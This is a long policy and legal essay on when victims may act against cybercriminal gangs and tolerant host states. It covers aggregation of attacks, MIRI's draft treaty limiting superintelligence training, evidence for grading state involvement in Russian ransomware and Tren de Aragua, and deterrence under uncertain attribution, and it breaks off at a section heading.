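An attack that stops a crane or locks a computer seldom counts as an armed attack, so a victim usually cannot claim self-defence against a gang that commits many minor crimes. Under the *accumulation of events* doctrine, a victim may judge related attacks by their combined gravity. Just Security's *Aggregating Illegality* applies this idea to ransomware. Gangs used their own websites to claim 6,883 attacks in 2025, 19% more than the year before. Lawyers who examine each attack separately may overlook a campaign made up of many small crimes.

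The International Court of Justice has considered attacks as a series in several cases. In *Nicaragua* it asked whether cross-border incursions might amount "singly or collectively" to an armed attack, and it raised a similar question in a later case about American strikes on Iranian oil platforms. Austria, Belgium, France and Singapore accept in their published positions on cyber operations that a series of smaller attacks can together amount to an armed attack.

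Suppose the gang in Arland closes 200 clinics in Besmark for a day each. No single closure would justify force, but together they might cause more deaths than a small bombing. If Besmark could count the closures together, and the total harm was grave enough, the unwilling-or-unable doctrine might allow it to act against the gang in Arland.

Besmark would first have to connect the incidents. Belgium's position calls for "links in time, source, and cause", and attacks by 200 unrelated criminals are not a campaign. Just Security warns that AI agents, programs that can carry out an attack step by step without human direction, will make such links harder to find because each agent may leave different traces. A state that adds up attacks therefore has more need to identify the attackers, even if the government's part matters less.

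The essay cites the legal scholar Christian Tams, who warned that the doctrine could become an "open-ended license to use force". It answers that victims can also add up attacks to establish lesser wrongs, which do not entitle them to use force. Canada, for example, accepts that a series of cyber activities may violate a state's sovereignty even if no single one would. This use of the doctrine is safer, but it helps less when a victim wants to avoid the question of government involvement. On the usual view, only a state can violate another state's sovereignty, so Besmark would have to link Arland to the campaign.

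Neither doctrine suits a training run that has harmed nobody. Even a hundred unlicensed runs do not add up to an armed attack if none of them is an attack. Anyone who wants governments to stop dangerous training early, without first settling who is to blame, has to propose a new rule.

### A draft rule for AI

The fullest attempt is the draft agreement published in November 2025 by the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft starts from the premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. It is meant to prevent *artificial superintelligence*, which Scher and colleagues define as AI so much better than humans at thinking that it could plan and carry out humanity's destruction.

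The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would monitor chips and training and could change the limits, subject to a veto by either country.

Article I requires each member not to develop superintelligence and to "prohibit and prevent" its development within its borders and jurisdiction. Read literally, this obliges members to succeed, which is more than due diligence requires. Members must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop such development in countries outside the coalition. They do not have to enforce the ban there themselves.

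Article IV limits training by size:

| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden unless the Technical Body makes an exception |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden unless the Technical Body makes an exception |

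No one could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. A cluster of that size running at full speed would pass 10²² FLOP in about a week, so an unmonitored group could break the reporting rule long before it neared the ceiling.

A member that discovers a run above the limits must report it to the Technical Body and halt it if it is still going. The run may resume only with the Technical Body's approval. These duties are the same whether the company deceived the government or the government quietly allowed the run to start. A deceived government could put itself on rung 1 of Healey's scale by reporting the run and switching off the machines.

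A limit on computing alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods divide the computing needed for a given level of ability by three each year. DeepSeek-R1 took four times the proposed ceiling to train, so at that rate developers could train an equally capable model within the ceiling after about 15 months. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much more efficient to train, along with research into better AI chips.

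The rules on research also cover projects that cross borders. Members may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, supply it with controlled chips or tools, or otherwise assist or encourage it. In Scher and colleagues' example, a company in one country employs someone in a second country who remotely operates chips in a third. Each government must stop the part under its jurisdiction. The investigator in Lin's story of George the hacker had to choose among Greece, China and Russia, but under this rule an inspector could approach all the governments concerned and ask each to do something different.

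### Inspections and deadlines

Members could give the coalition information from their intelligence agencies, and would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A member with credible information about a suspicious site can ask for a *challenge inspection* at short notice. The Executive Council has to approve it by consensus. The host must then give access within 24 hours, and officials from another member may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it. The host and the member that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year unless the Council changes the limit.

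Under Article XI, a member that receives a complaint from another member has to acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the member give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger measures.

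These steps would also give some evidence of the government's part, although that is not their main purpose. The host might open a building within a day and send its own police with the inspectors, or it might block the road. Scher and colleagues hope the deadlines are short enough for members to wait for a ruling before they act, but a large enough data centre could pass the ceiling before the five days were over.

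The requirement of consensus is a weakness because, as long as the Council consists of the United States and China, either can block an inspection of its own data centres. The draft leaves both free to gather intelligence independently, so they might still discover a forbidden run. Smaller members would have no such veto, and most would have far less intelligence.

### Protective Actions

Article XII lets members take *Protective Actions* if other measures fail. These include sabotage by cyber attack, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A member may take them against any "State or other actor", inside or outside the coalition, if credible evidence shows that it is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the main limits, or is about to.

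Under Article XII, the test is what is happening at the site, regardless of whether the host government knew of the run, could have stopped it or ordered it. If a company in Arland is secretly training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, Besmark needs credible evidence of the training to act, but no evidence about Arland's government. It also does not have to prove the company's purpose, because under Article II anyone who trains above the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence.

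The unwilling-or-unable doctrine requires the victim to consider whether the host is willing and able to act. Article XII requires this only indirectly, through its requirement of necessity. Besmark has no need to bomb the machines if Arland's police are on their way to switch them off. If Arland refuses to send anyone, the case for force is stronger. The choice of measure therefore depends partly on Arland's willingness and capacity to act, but not on its guilt.

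The text contains several safeguards:

- Except in emergencies, members must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.
- An action must be necessary and proportionate, and must keep harm to civilians as low as is practical.
- Members may not use it to seize territory or resources or to change a government.
- The acting state must publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, as soon as security permits.
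- The Executive Council reviews every action and can penalise a member that misused the power.

Other members agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression or retaliate for it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the threat of force implicit. They state it openly because they think a clear threat deters better, and because the text can then set limits on the use of force. They also argue that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it believes its survival requires. If they are right, omitting Article XII would remove the safeguards but not the danger of force.

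### Pretext, escalation and countries that never joined

A government could use the article as a pretext, claiming to have found a secret training run when it wanted to destroy a rival's computing industry. It might also be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Article XII does not define "credible evidence", and the assumption about purpose means that an accuser needs only to show, or claim to show, that a run was too large. The Executive Council would review the action only after the damage was done. It would apparently need consensus to condemn the action, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

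The promise not to retaliate binds only members. A country outside the coalition could treat a strike on its data centre as an ordinary armed attack and respond with force, and some of the countries that might stay outside have nuclear weapons. Members might also break the promise, particularly if foreign missiles had killed their citizens. The danger of retaliation is greatest when the host government is innocent, because it has been attacked over something it did not know about and might have stopped if asked.

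The precedents in the draft give little guidance about such a host. Scher and colleagues cite the US-led bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet sabotage, and the Israeli and US air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Each targeted a state's own programme, so nobody had to ask whether the government was in control. These cases show that powerful states sometimes act against dangerous technology, but not that the actions were lawful or that a state may attack a private company's building in a country whose government has been deceived.

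The legality of acting is most doubtful against countries that never joined the treaty. Article XII refers to violations by non-members, but a state cannot breach a treaty limit that does not bind it. The draft relies instead on the right of self-defence and says that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive action. Deeks notes that most states and scholars accept self-defence against an imminent armed attack, though they disagree about what "imminent" means. A training run is not an armed attack, and whether it would lead to anything comparable is disputed. This objection may seem pedantic to someone who is certain that the model will kill everyone, but a government that expects the model to design medicines will take it seriously.

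Members are in a different position because they would have accepted the article in advance. Consent can make force on a state's territory lawful, at least in some circumstances, but lawyers could still argue about consent that a country gave years ago and now wants to withdraw. A member may leave after giving 12 months' notice, and during that time it must give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable. The remaining members could still take Protective Actions against it after it leaves.

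The safest legal basis for acting against an outsider would be authorisation by the Security Council, where Britain, France and Russia have vetoes as well as the United States and China. All five would have to agree, which would probably take time. Sanctions, refusal to sell chips and other lawful pressure would raise fewer difficulties, and the draft puts them first. Article XII does not provide for compensation, so members could also adopt a version of Blum and Goldberg's proposal and pay an innocent host for the damage.

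### Deterrence without an agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe how states could restrain one another's AI projects without a treaty. If a state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyber attacks and, if those failed, perhaps by striking data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and expect the threat to discourage states from racing for dominance.

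Their approach resembles Article XII in directing the response at the project. But they are mainly concerned with states that compete for power, rather than with a government deceived by a company on its own territory. MIRI's draft would also give everyone the same numerical limit and a procedure for answering suspicions, whereas under deterrence by sabotage each rival would decide for itself when a project had become intolerable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make clear in advance how they would escalate, which would reduce the risk of misunderstanding. Yet covert sabotage works best when the target does not know what happened. If Besmark secretly disabled the company's machines, Arland's government might mistake the failure for a technical fault and never learn of a training run it could have shut down itself.

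## Whether evidence can tell tolerance from encouragement and direction

Besmark can disable a gang's servers without knowing what Arland's ministers told the gang. To grade the Arland government's involvement or hold it legally responsible, Besmark needs evidence of what officials knew, did and said, and the best evidence is in Arland's files. Besmark therefore has to rely on leaks and on what it can see from outside, such as arrests, speeches and the choice of victims.

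Evidence helps separate two rungs of Healey's scale only if it would be more likely on one than on the other. Suppose Besmark thinks Arland is four times as likely to be ignoring the gang as ordering its attacks, and then hears a minister praise the gang on television. Using invented figures, ministers might do this in 50% of the cases where they ordered an attack and 40% of the cases where they ignored one. The praise then multiplies the odds of an order by 50/40, or 1.25, and moves them only from 1:4 to about 1:3. A message in which an officer names the port and the hour might come to light in 30% of ordered attacks, while forgery or misreading might make such a message seem to exist in only 1% of ignored ones. It would multiply the original odds by 30, to 7.5:1 in favour of an order.

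### Signs for each rung

The table derives the main signs from Healey's definitions.

| Rung | Signs for it | Signs against it | Other rungs that fit similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibited | Police share records and make arrests soon after a request | Suspects quickly go free or learn of raids beforehand | 3, if the raids are for show |
| 2. Prohibited but inadequate | No suitable law or investigators; the government accepts outside help | The same police solve similar crimes against local victims | 3 |
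| 3. Ignored | Officials know the suspects, who live openly; requests go unanswered | Long sentences for the leaders | 2, or 5 if help is hidden |
| 4. Encouraged | Ministers or state media urge people to attack | Praise comes only afterwards, or officials condemn the attack | 3 or 5 |
| 5. Shaped | Officials give money, tools or warnings about police inquiries | The officer acts for a bribe, against policy | 3 or 6 |
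| 6. Coordinated | Messages suggest targets or timing | The gang had already made its plans | 5 or 7 |
| 7. Ordered | Officials set a task and a deadline, and the gang reports back | The gang can refuse without penalty | 6, or 9 if the gang is a front |
| 8. Rogue-conducted | State hackers attack, and leaders punish them on finding out | The unit carries on or wins promotion | 9 |
| 9. Executed | State hackers attack on orders from above | Leaders try to stop the unit | 7 or 8 |
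| 10. Integrated | Officers and outsiders share a commander and a plan | Each group chose the target separately | 7 or 9 |

A request for help is usually the quickest test, but Besmark has to watch what happens after the reply. In its 2021 report, Recorded Future quoted Milan Patel, a former chief technology officer of the FBI's cyber division, as saying that when the FBI gave Russia a suspect's name, the suspect would disappear and later turn up working for the Russian government. In the first week, the disappearance could look like an arrest by a government on rung 1.

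Comparing victims can help separate rungs 2 and 3. If Arland's police catch hackers who rob local banks but never those who rob foreign ones, they have investigators and are choosing where to use them.

Public praise for an attack is easy to find but hard to interpret, because a politician may want credit for something he had nothing to do with. Payments can be more informative if investigators can tell who paid whom. A security service that pays a gang may be supporting it or buying a particular attack, while a gang that pays an officer may be buying protection that his superiors know nothing about.

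### Whom Russia arrests

The best-documented attempt to infer a government's intentions from its arrests concerns Russian ransomware. Recorded Future's *Dark Covenant 3.0* (October 2025) compares the criminals Russia pursued with those it left alone. It concentrates on May 2024 to September 2025, during Operation Endgame, an international police campaign against the services that ransomware gangs rely on. It draws on police announcements, statements by Russian prosecutors and courts, media reports, posts on criminal forums and leaked chats.

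In September 2024, American and European authorities seized infrastructure belonging to Cryptex, a cryptocurrency exchange, and UAPS, a payment system. The US government alleged that these and a related service had laundered over a billion dollars. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced its own case against Cryptex and UAPS, and said it had arrested nearly 100 people and seized $16 million in roubles. Recorded Future doubts that anyone could prepare raids across several regions so quickly, and infers that Russian authorities had been watching them for some time. If so, the authorities knew about the services and could have acted sooner, which would put the government on rung 3 until the raids.

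Russia treated the leaders of Trickbot and Conti differently. Trickbot was the criminal group whose members developed the Conti ransomware. In May 2025, German police announced that four more of its members were on the European Union's most-wanted list. One was Vitalii Kovalev, whom the police identify as "Stern", Conti's leader. Recorded Future saw no Russian action against any of the four, and concludes that Moscow protects criminals who are useful to its intelligence services and gives up those who only handle money.

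The contrast is real but less clear than this conclusion suggests. Russian media reported in July 2024 that police had arrested another man whom Germany wanted over Trickbot, and in September a Conti member told a colleague he had just left custody. Recorded Future itself thinks some arrests never became public, so its analysts may have missed others. The Investigative Committee, which ran the Cryptex raids, is also separate from the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The difference in treatment could partly reflect which agency had an interest in a case, or which suspects had more influential protectors.

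Light sentences are another sign of state protection, but the Russian record is mixed. Courts gave suspended sentences to suspects in a theft from the payment company RBS WorldPay. In October 2024, however, a court sentenced four members of the ransomware gang REvil to between four and a half and six years in prison. Four others received five years in June 2025 but went free because of time already spent in custody. Even consistent leniency would be weak evidence of protection, since courts could be habitually lenient toward people who rob foreigners without secret instructions from the state.

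An arrest does not show that the state had no use for the suspect. In April 2025, Russian police arrested the heads of Aeza, a hosting company, over its alleged role in running a drug market. Aeza had also hosted some of the infrastructure for a pro-Kremlin disinformation campaign.

Recorded Future's view of how the Russian state deals with cybercriminals is hard to test, because the company counts both inaction and arrests as support for it. In 2021 it argued that Russian services watch the criminal underground so closely that a lack of punishment shows tolerance or approval. In 2023 it judged that prominent arrests looked more like reputation management than a break with cybercrime, and by 2025 it regarded selective arrests as a sign that the state manages the market. A long prison sentence for somebody like Kovalev would be some evidence against this view.

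The company sells threat intelligence and uses private sources that outsiders cannot check. The cover of its study describes a shift "from tolerance to state control", but the body describes the evidence that Conti took tasks from intelligence officials as anecdotal. The methodology section presents the evidence more fairly, calling the events in the study "indicators, not dispositive proof" of what the Russian state wants.

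US government accusations support the narrower claim that Russian services recruit criminals. In 2017 US prosecutors charged two FSB officers over the theft of data on 500 million Yahoo accounts, alleging that the officers had recruited Alexsey Belan, a hacker already wanted in the United States, and let him profit from the break-in. In 2019 the US Treasury said that Maksim Yakubets, a leader of the gang Evil Corp, had been working for the FSB in 2017. These accusations come from a rival government, but they concern named people and particular acts. They do not show how Moscow decides whom to arrest.

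### What a gang says in private

Conti publicly supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Two days later, someone began publishing the group's internal messages, according to *Inside ransomware groups* (Phipps and Nurse, 2026). The leak contained more than 60,000 messages, most of them about ordinary business such as pay, recruitment and time off.

A few of the messages concern officials. *Assessing the Political Motivations Behind Ransomware Attacks* (Nershi and Grossman, 2022) describes an FSB request to hack Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, to get its work on the poisoning of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Stern and a manager called "Mango" agreed because they were "patriots", and Conti later handed over stolen documents. On another occasion, a government contact told Stern that the police had reopened a case against the gang at the United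 States' request. The contact said the investigation would not be serious but advised Stern to lie low for at least ten days.

These messages place different operations on different rungs. The Bellingcat hack belongs on rung 6, or on rung 7 if the FSB's request was really an order. The warning to Stern looks like the informal support of rung 5, unless his contact was selling information privately. Nershi and Grossman describe no official request behind Conti's attack on the Irish health service or its disruption of hospitals, so on their evidence these belong on rung 3. Stanford FSI's *New Paper*, a summary of a later version of the study, says that Conti generally operated independently of the state but cooperated on at least one state-backed operation.

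Even private messages can leave the state's role unclear. A Conti member called "Professor" had contacts in the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, who wanted information about COVID-19. Recorded Future cannot tell from his remarks whether he was an informant or was paying bribes to avoid arrest. Conti also broke into Academi, a US private military company, in July 2020. The Russian government seems to have received some of the stolen files, but Recorded Future does not know whether an official asked for them or the hackers volunteered them.

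Recorded Future agrees with Nershi and Grossman about much of this, but their agreement adds little because both rely on the same leak. Nershi and Grossman's account of the official contacts also draws largely on press reports and security companies' interpretations of the leak.

People who leak chats have their own motives. The Cipher Brief's *Fighting Back Against the Ransomware Gangs* reports that in February 2025 someone published nearly 200,000 messages from another gang, Black Basta, with a note saying the gang had "crossed the line" by hacking Russian banks. A hostile leaker could leave out or change messages. In the Black Basta chats, a malware developer claimed that Trickbot's leader had links to the FSB. That claim is hearsay, and criminals have reason to exaggerate such links because protection impresses recruits and rivals.

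Some of the contents of the leaked Conti chats can be checked. Researchers have used cryptocurrency addresses associated with the group to estimate its salaries and revenue, but there is no similar record for checking a remark about a friend in the security services.

### What the timing of attacks can show

Nershi and Grossman also looked for state influence in the pattern of attacks, since that evidence does not depend on whether anyone told the truth about officials. From the websites where gangs threaten to publish stolen data, they collected records of 4,194 victims in 102 countries, attacked between May 2019 and May 2022. Eight gangs based in Russia attacked 1,910 of the victims, and 47 gangs based elsewhere or of unknown origin attacked the rest.

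They then counted daily attacks from February 2020 to April 2022 in the six countries with the most victims: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Italy. All but Britain held a national election in that period. They used a regression to compare the months before an election with other times, allowing for differences between countries and for changes that affected all six in a given month.

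| Period before the election | Extra attacks a day by Russia-based gangs | Extra attacks a day by other gangs |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| Two months | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| Three months | 0.42 | 0.17 |

The increases were statistically significant only for Russia-based gangs. Nershi and Grossman also measured the chance that a country suffered at least one attack on a given day, which rose by 7 to 10 percentage points for Russia-based gangs before an election. They take the difference between Russia-based and other gangs as evidence against a purely financial explanation, because every gang should have attacked more if victims were simply more willing to pay before an election.

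But one significant result and one insignificant result do not show that two groups differ. The other gangs' attacks also rose, and the estimates for them are imprecise. If the two sets of estimates are independent, the largest gap between them is about 1.3 times its standard error (a measure of chance variation), and statisticians usually look for about two. There were also only five elections, and Italy's was a vote in parliament. More than half of the victims were in the United States, which had only one presidential election in the period, so anything else that drew Russian gangs to American companies in late 2020 could look like an election effect.

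If the increase is real, it could have several causes. Gangs might be trying to damage election systems or cause chaos. Or hackers who break into foreign networks for the Russian government before an election might reuse the same methods to make money in their free time. Nershi and Grossman tested these explanations by looking at the victims. Attacks on government bodies rose slightly. Attacks on media, finance, energy and utilities, the likely targets for someone who wanted chaos, did not rise and at three months fell. Most of the increase was in other sectors, which tentatively supports the idea that hackers were reusing their methods. If so, the state is on a high rung for its own espionage but may be no higher than rung 3 for the ransomware.

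Stanford FSI also reports that after the invasion of Ukraine, companies that left Russia were more likely to suffer attacks, while the total number of attacks fell. Officials may have encouraged the attacks on those companies as retaliation, or patriotic criminals may have acted out of their own anger. The total may have fallen because Russia had recruited the hackers for the war. But the invasion also divided gangs that had both Russian and Ukrainian members, which could explain the fall too.

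Gangs' avoidance of certain victims is just as ambiguous. Some Russian-language ransomware checks a computer's keyboard settings and shuts down if it finds Russian or one of several other languages from the region. Recorded Future has seen operators extend this protection to Brazil, India, China and other members of the BRICS group. A gang would behave this way whether it was under orders or only wanted to avoid trouble with the police at home.

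### A permissive environment in Venezuela

US intelligence agencies had to separate tolerance from direction when they studied Tren de Aragua, a gang that began in a Venezuelan prison and spread to other countries. On 15 March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 to deport people accused of belonging to the gang. The act allows the government to remove citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it. Trump said the gang acted "at the direction, clandestine or otherwise" of Nicolás Maduro's government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence memo disputes Trump claim that Tren de Aragua is coordinating* (2025).

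The agencies had already reached a different conclusion in February and confirmed it in a memo of 7 April, the National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025). They judged that a "permissive environment" in Venezuela let the gang operate, but that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with it and was not directing its operations in the United States (El Salvador Now, *U.S. intelligence agencies contradict Trump's Tren de Aragua claims*, 2025).

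Several kinds of evidence supported this judgement. CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* lists earlier police crackdowns on the gang, signs that the government saw it as a threat, and comparisons with armed groups that Caracas does direct. The comparisons are especially useful because they show what direction by the same government looks like. The gang's structure also counted against direction, because its cells were small and loosely organised and some criminals used its name without any direct tie to its leaders. An official told the New York Times that the agencies thought the gang too disorganised to carry out government orders, according to RealClearWorld's *U.S. Intel* (2025).

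The same episode could be evidence for several rungs. In 2023 Venezuelan forces cleared the gang out of Tocorón prison, its base, but its leaders escaped. The National Intelligence Council thought low-level military and political figures might have helped them. It said the government may have raided the prison to disrupt the gang or to counter press reports linking the gang to Maduro. The first motive fits rung 1 or 2, and the second fits a government on rung 3 that wants to look stricter than it is.

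FBI analysts accepted the overall judgement but added that they believed some Venezuelan officials helped gang members to migrate and used them as proxies in the United States and four South American countries. If so, those officials' role in some operations would be at least on rung 5. According to the Latin Times, the FBI based this view on statements by seven detained migrants.

According to Reader Supported News' *Spy Agencies Do Not Think Venezuela Directs Gang, Declassified Memo Shows*, analysts at the other agencies asked whether the detainees could have known what they claimed, whether they had given details that could be corroborated, and whether their legal troubles gave them a reason to lie. Most of the agencies did not find credible the reports that Venezuelan leaders directed the migration.

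The administration kept to its policy. CSIS recounts that Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, asked the council in March to "rethink" its assessment. He argued that sending gang members abroad was a hostile act even if Venezuela was not specifically tasking them. In April he wrote that the document needed rewriting so that nobody could use it against the president or the director. A spokesperson for the director called the press account of his emails false. CSIS notes that it is normal to ask for a fresh look at new evidence, but not for a particular answer.

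The government later relied heavily on the FBI's view in one court case and opposed adding the council's memo to the record, according to the ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025), a filing by the deportees' lawyers. In August 2026 an appeals court dismissed a challenge to the deportations without deciding whether Trump had used the law properly, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026).

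The agencies managed to separate tolerance from direction, at least to their own satisfaction. Their distinction did not decide the policy, partly because the law offered the administration nothing for a government that merely tolerated the gang. An assessment can also go out of date. In June 2026 Trump announced that the United States and Venezuela had together killed the gang's leader, Héctor Guerrero Flores, according to Blanco (2026), in *Who was Niño Guerrero?*

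### Officials who work for themselves

Some officials in a government may hunt a gang while others protect it. The Indiana Lawyer's *Declassified intelligence memo contradicts Trump's claims linking gang to Venezuelan government* reports that middle- and low-ranking Venezuelan officials may have formed ties with Tren de Aragua for money. In Russia, some Conti members thought that the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic towards ransomware and that the police sided with the Americans.

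Sometimes the same person works for the state and in the criminal underground. Dmitry Dokuchaev, one of the FSB officers charged over Yahoo, had been a criminal hacker before the FSB recruited him, reportedly by threatening to prosecute him. Recorded Future writes that he went on hacking for money while helping with state operations. It cites a report that he and his colleagues created Mazafaka, a Russian crime forum. Krebs on Security's *Russia's War on Ukraine* says that one of the forum's founders was a lawyer who served as an officer in military intelligence, a separate agency from the FSB. Such overlaps show close ties between Russian intelligence and criminal hackers, but they don't establish that anyone directed a particular attack.

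Investigators can try to tell a corrupt officer from a state policy by looking at what happens when he leaves or someone exposes him. A gang that bought protection from one man should lose it when he moves to another post. If his successor continues the arrangement, or his superiors promote him after a scandal, policy is the better explanation. Investigators can also look at what the gang gives the officer in return. An officer who takes only cash may be working for himself, but one who asks for files on foreign journalists is probably serving his agency. These tests take time, and finding out what the gang provided usually requires access to its messages.

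### False trails

States can disguise their own attacks as crime. In January 2022, about six weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, attackers used malware called WhisperGate that looked like ransomware but simply destroyed data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Financial Incentives May Explain the Perceived Lack of Ransomware* suggests that the disguise may have been meant to make victims suspect criminals rather than war. An analyst fooled by the disguise would look for a government on rung 3 when the right answer might be rung 9. Analysts can detect such a disguise by examining the ransom system, because a criminal who wants payment needs some way to restore the data.

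Criminals also pretend to be other criminals. When a gang calling itself Babuk 2.0 appeared in January 2025, about 90% of the victims on its website were already listed on other gangs' sites. An analyst inferring a government's interests from that list would mostly have been studying other gangs' attacks.

### When a state has reason to use outsiders

Investigators often connect an attack to a state by asking who benefits. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, warns that this produces false positives because many states have a motive for any given attack. He proposes that, before examining the technical traces, investigators ask which states would gain from using outsiders to carry out the attack.

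In his model, a state uses private hackers so that it can deny involvement, but the more it helps them, the easier it becomes to link it to the attack. How much help it should give depends on how far the hackers share its goals, how much support they need to attack the target, and how much the state values success compared with avoiding exposure. If the target is so well defended that private hackers would need close direction, the state may do better to use its own forces.

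A state is best placed when skilled hackers already agree with it, because it only has to refrain from prosecuting or extraditing them. If skilled hackers oppose its policy, it has to bribe or threaten them, which leaves more evidence. If loyal hackers lack skill, it has to train and equip them, which is riskier still. A state with money but no capable hackers of its own might hire mercenaries anyway.

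Canfil concludes that states have reason to delegate in fewer situations than people suppose, so investigators can rule out some suspects. The article sets out a theory but does not test it against known cases. The theory helps least in the hardest cases, where a country has skilled, patriotic hackers. The model predicts that a state using these hackers will do almost nothing visible, and a state that merely ignores them will look the same. Such hackers are also the most likely to attack the state's enemies without being asked. Canfil's method can therefore help an investigator choose between countries, but it cannot show whether a particular country is on rung 3 or rung 6.

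### How sure a victim can be, and how soon

An intelligence judgement usually contains two kinds of uncertainty. Words such as "probably" describe how likely something is, while a *confidence level* describes how good the evidence is. Analysts can judge that a government is probably not directing a gang but have low confidence in that judgement because their sources are few or unreliable.

The agencies had "moderate" confidence in their early assessment of Tren de Aragua, with "low" confidence in some supporting points, according to RealClearWorld. The FBI had "medium" confidence in its own view. Because these labels were so similar, a reader had to use the descriptions of the sources to choose between the two views. A minister who receives a rung and a confidence level should therefore also ask what the confidence is based on, such as seven detainees or a record of police raids.

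The first assessment took about a month, which CSIS calls normal for such work, and the agencies already knew a good deal about Venezuela. Investigations of individuals take much longer. US prosecutors brought charges over the 2014 Yahoo break-in about three years after it happened. German police publicly identified Kovalev as Stern more than three years after the Conti leak.

The table gives rough estimates for a victim with good intelligence services. They are extrapolations from a handful of cases.

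| Question | Rungs | What usually answers it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the government help when asked? | 1 and 2, or 3 and above | A precise request and what follows it | Days to weeks |
| Can it act? | 2 or 3 | How its police treat similar crimes at home | Weeks to months |
| Does it encourage attacks publicly? | 3 or 4 | Speeches and state media | Days |
| Does it help secretly, and how much? | 3 to 6 | Leaks, informants and payment records | Often years, or never |
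| Did it suggest the attack or order it? | 6 or 7 | The messages, and what refusal would have cost | Seldom known |
| Did outsiders attack, or state hackers? | 7 or 9 | Identifying the people involved | Months to years |
| Did the leaders approve? | 8 or 9 | Internal records, or punishment afterwards | Seldom known during the attack |

A victim can find out early whether a government will cooperate by making a request. It has no similar way to find out what an officer told a gang in private. Getting that evidence depends heavily on luck. The FSB's request to Conti might still be secret if there had been no quarrel over Ukraine.

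A week after the cranes stop, an analyst could reasonably tell Besmark's president that Arland has refused to help and is probably somewhere on rungs 3 to 6, but could only guess which rung.

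## Whether pressure on a tolerant government works

Once Arland has refused to help, Besmark's president must decide whether to try the diplomatic pressure and sanctions that Healey recommends. These measures can protect the port only if they make Arland's ministers act against the gang or make other governments less willing to shelter similar gangs.

### Threats when the culprit is uncertain

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) uses game theory to work out how a defender can deter attacks when it is unsure who carried them out. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker, chosen at random, gets an opportunity to strike and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a *signal*, meaning all its evidence about whether an attack happened and who was behind it. The signal can miss a real attack, indicate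 one that never happened or point to the wrong attacker. The defender then decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone.

An attacker gains *x*, which only it knows, from a successful attack and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gains *y*, which is less than 1, by retaliating against a guilty party and loses 1 − *y* by retaliating against an innocent one. The defender therefore retaliates only when it thinks the probability of guilt is above 1 − *y*. If *y* is 0.25, it must be more than 75% sure.

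An attacker strikes when the value of the attack, *x*, is greater than the increase in the risk of retaliation that the attack causes. Suppose Arland would face sanctions 70% of the time if it attacked and 50% of the time if it did not. Only the extra 20 percentage points deter it, so it will attack whenever *x* is greater than 0.2.

The same calculation applies if Arland is choosing whether to tolerate a gang. Healey's rule holds a nation responsible for whatever comes from its territory, which gives Arland no reason to behave better if the penalty is the same whether or not it tolerates the gang. His telephone call between presidents helps because it offers Arland a way to avoid the penalty.

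Suspicion of one country also protects the others. If the evidence from Besmark's port fits Arland and a third country, Corland, equally well, and both attack equally often, Besmark should consider each 50% likely to be guilty. If Arland starts to attack three times as often as Corland, the same evidence makes Arland 75% likely to be guilty and Corland only 25%. Corland then runs less risk of retaliation and has reason to attack more. Baliga and colleagues prove that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, none of the others attacks less, and they generally attack more. This escalation has a limit because suspicion depends on relative rates. If every attacker doubled its attacks, each would be about as suspect as before.

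They see this logic in the attack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. According to US authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses, and North Korea was already notorious for hacking. Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if his first instinct after every attack were to retaliate against Russia and China.

A government can similarly deflect blame for its own attacks onto its citizens. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* cites Titan Rain, a series of intrusions that experts suspected the Chinese government of running, although rogue Chinese civilians could have been responsible.

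### When better detection backfires

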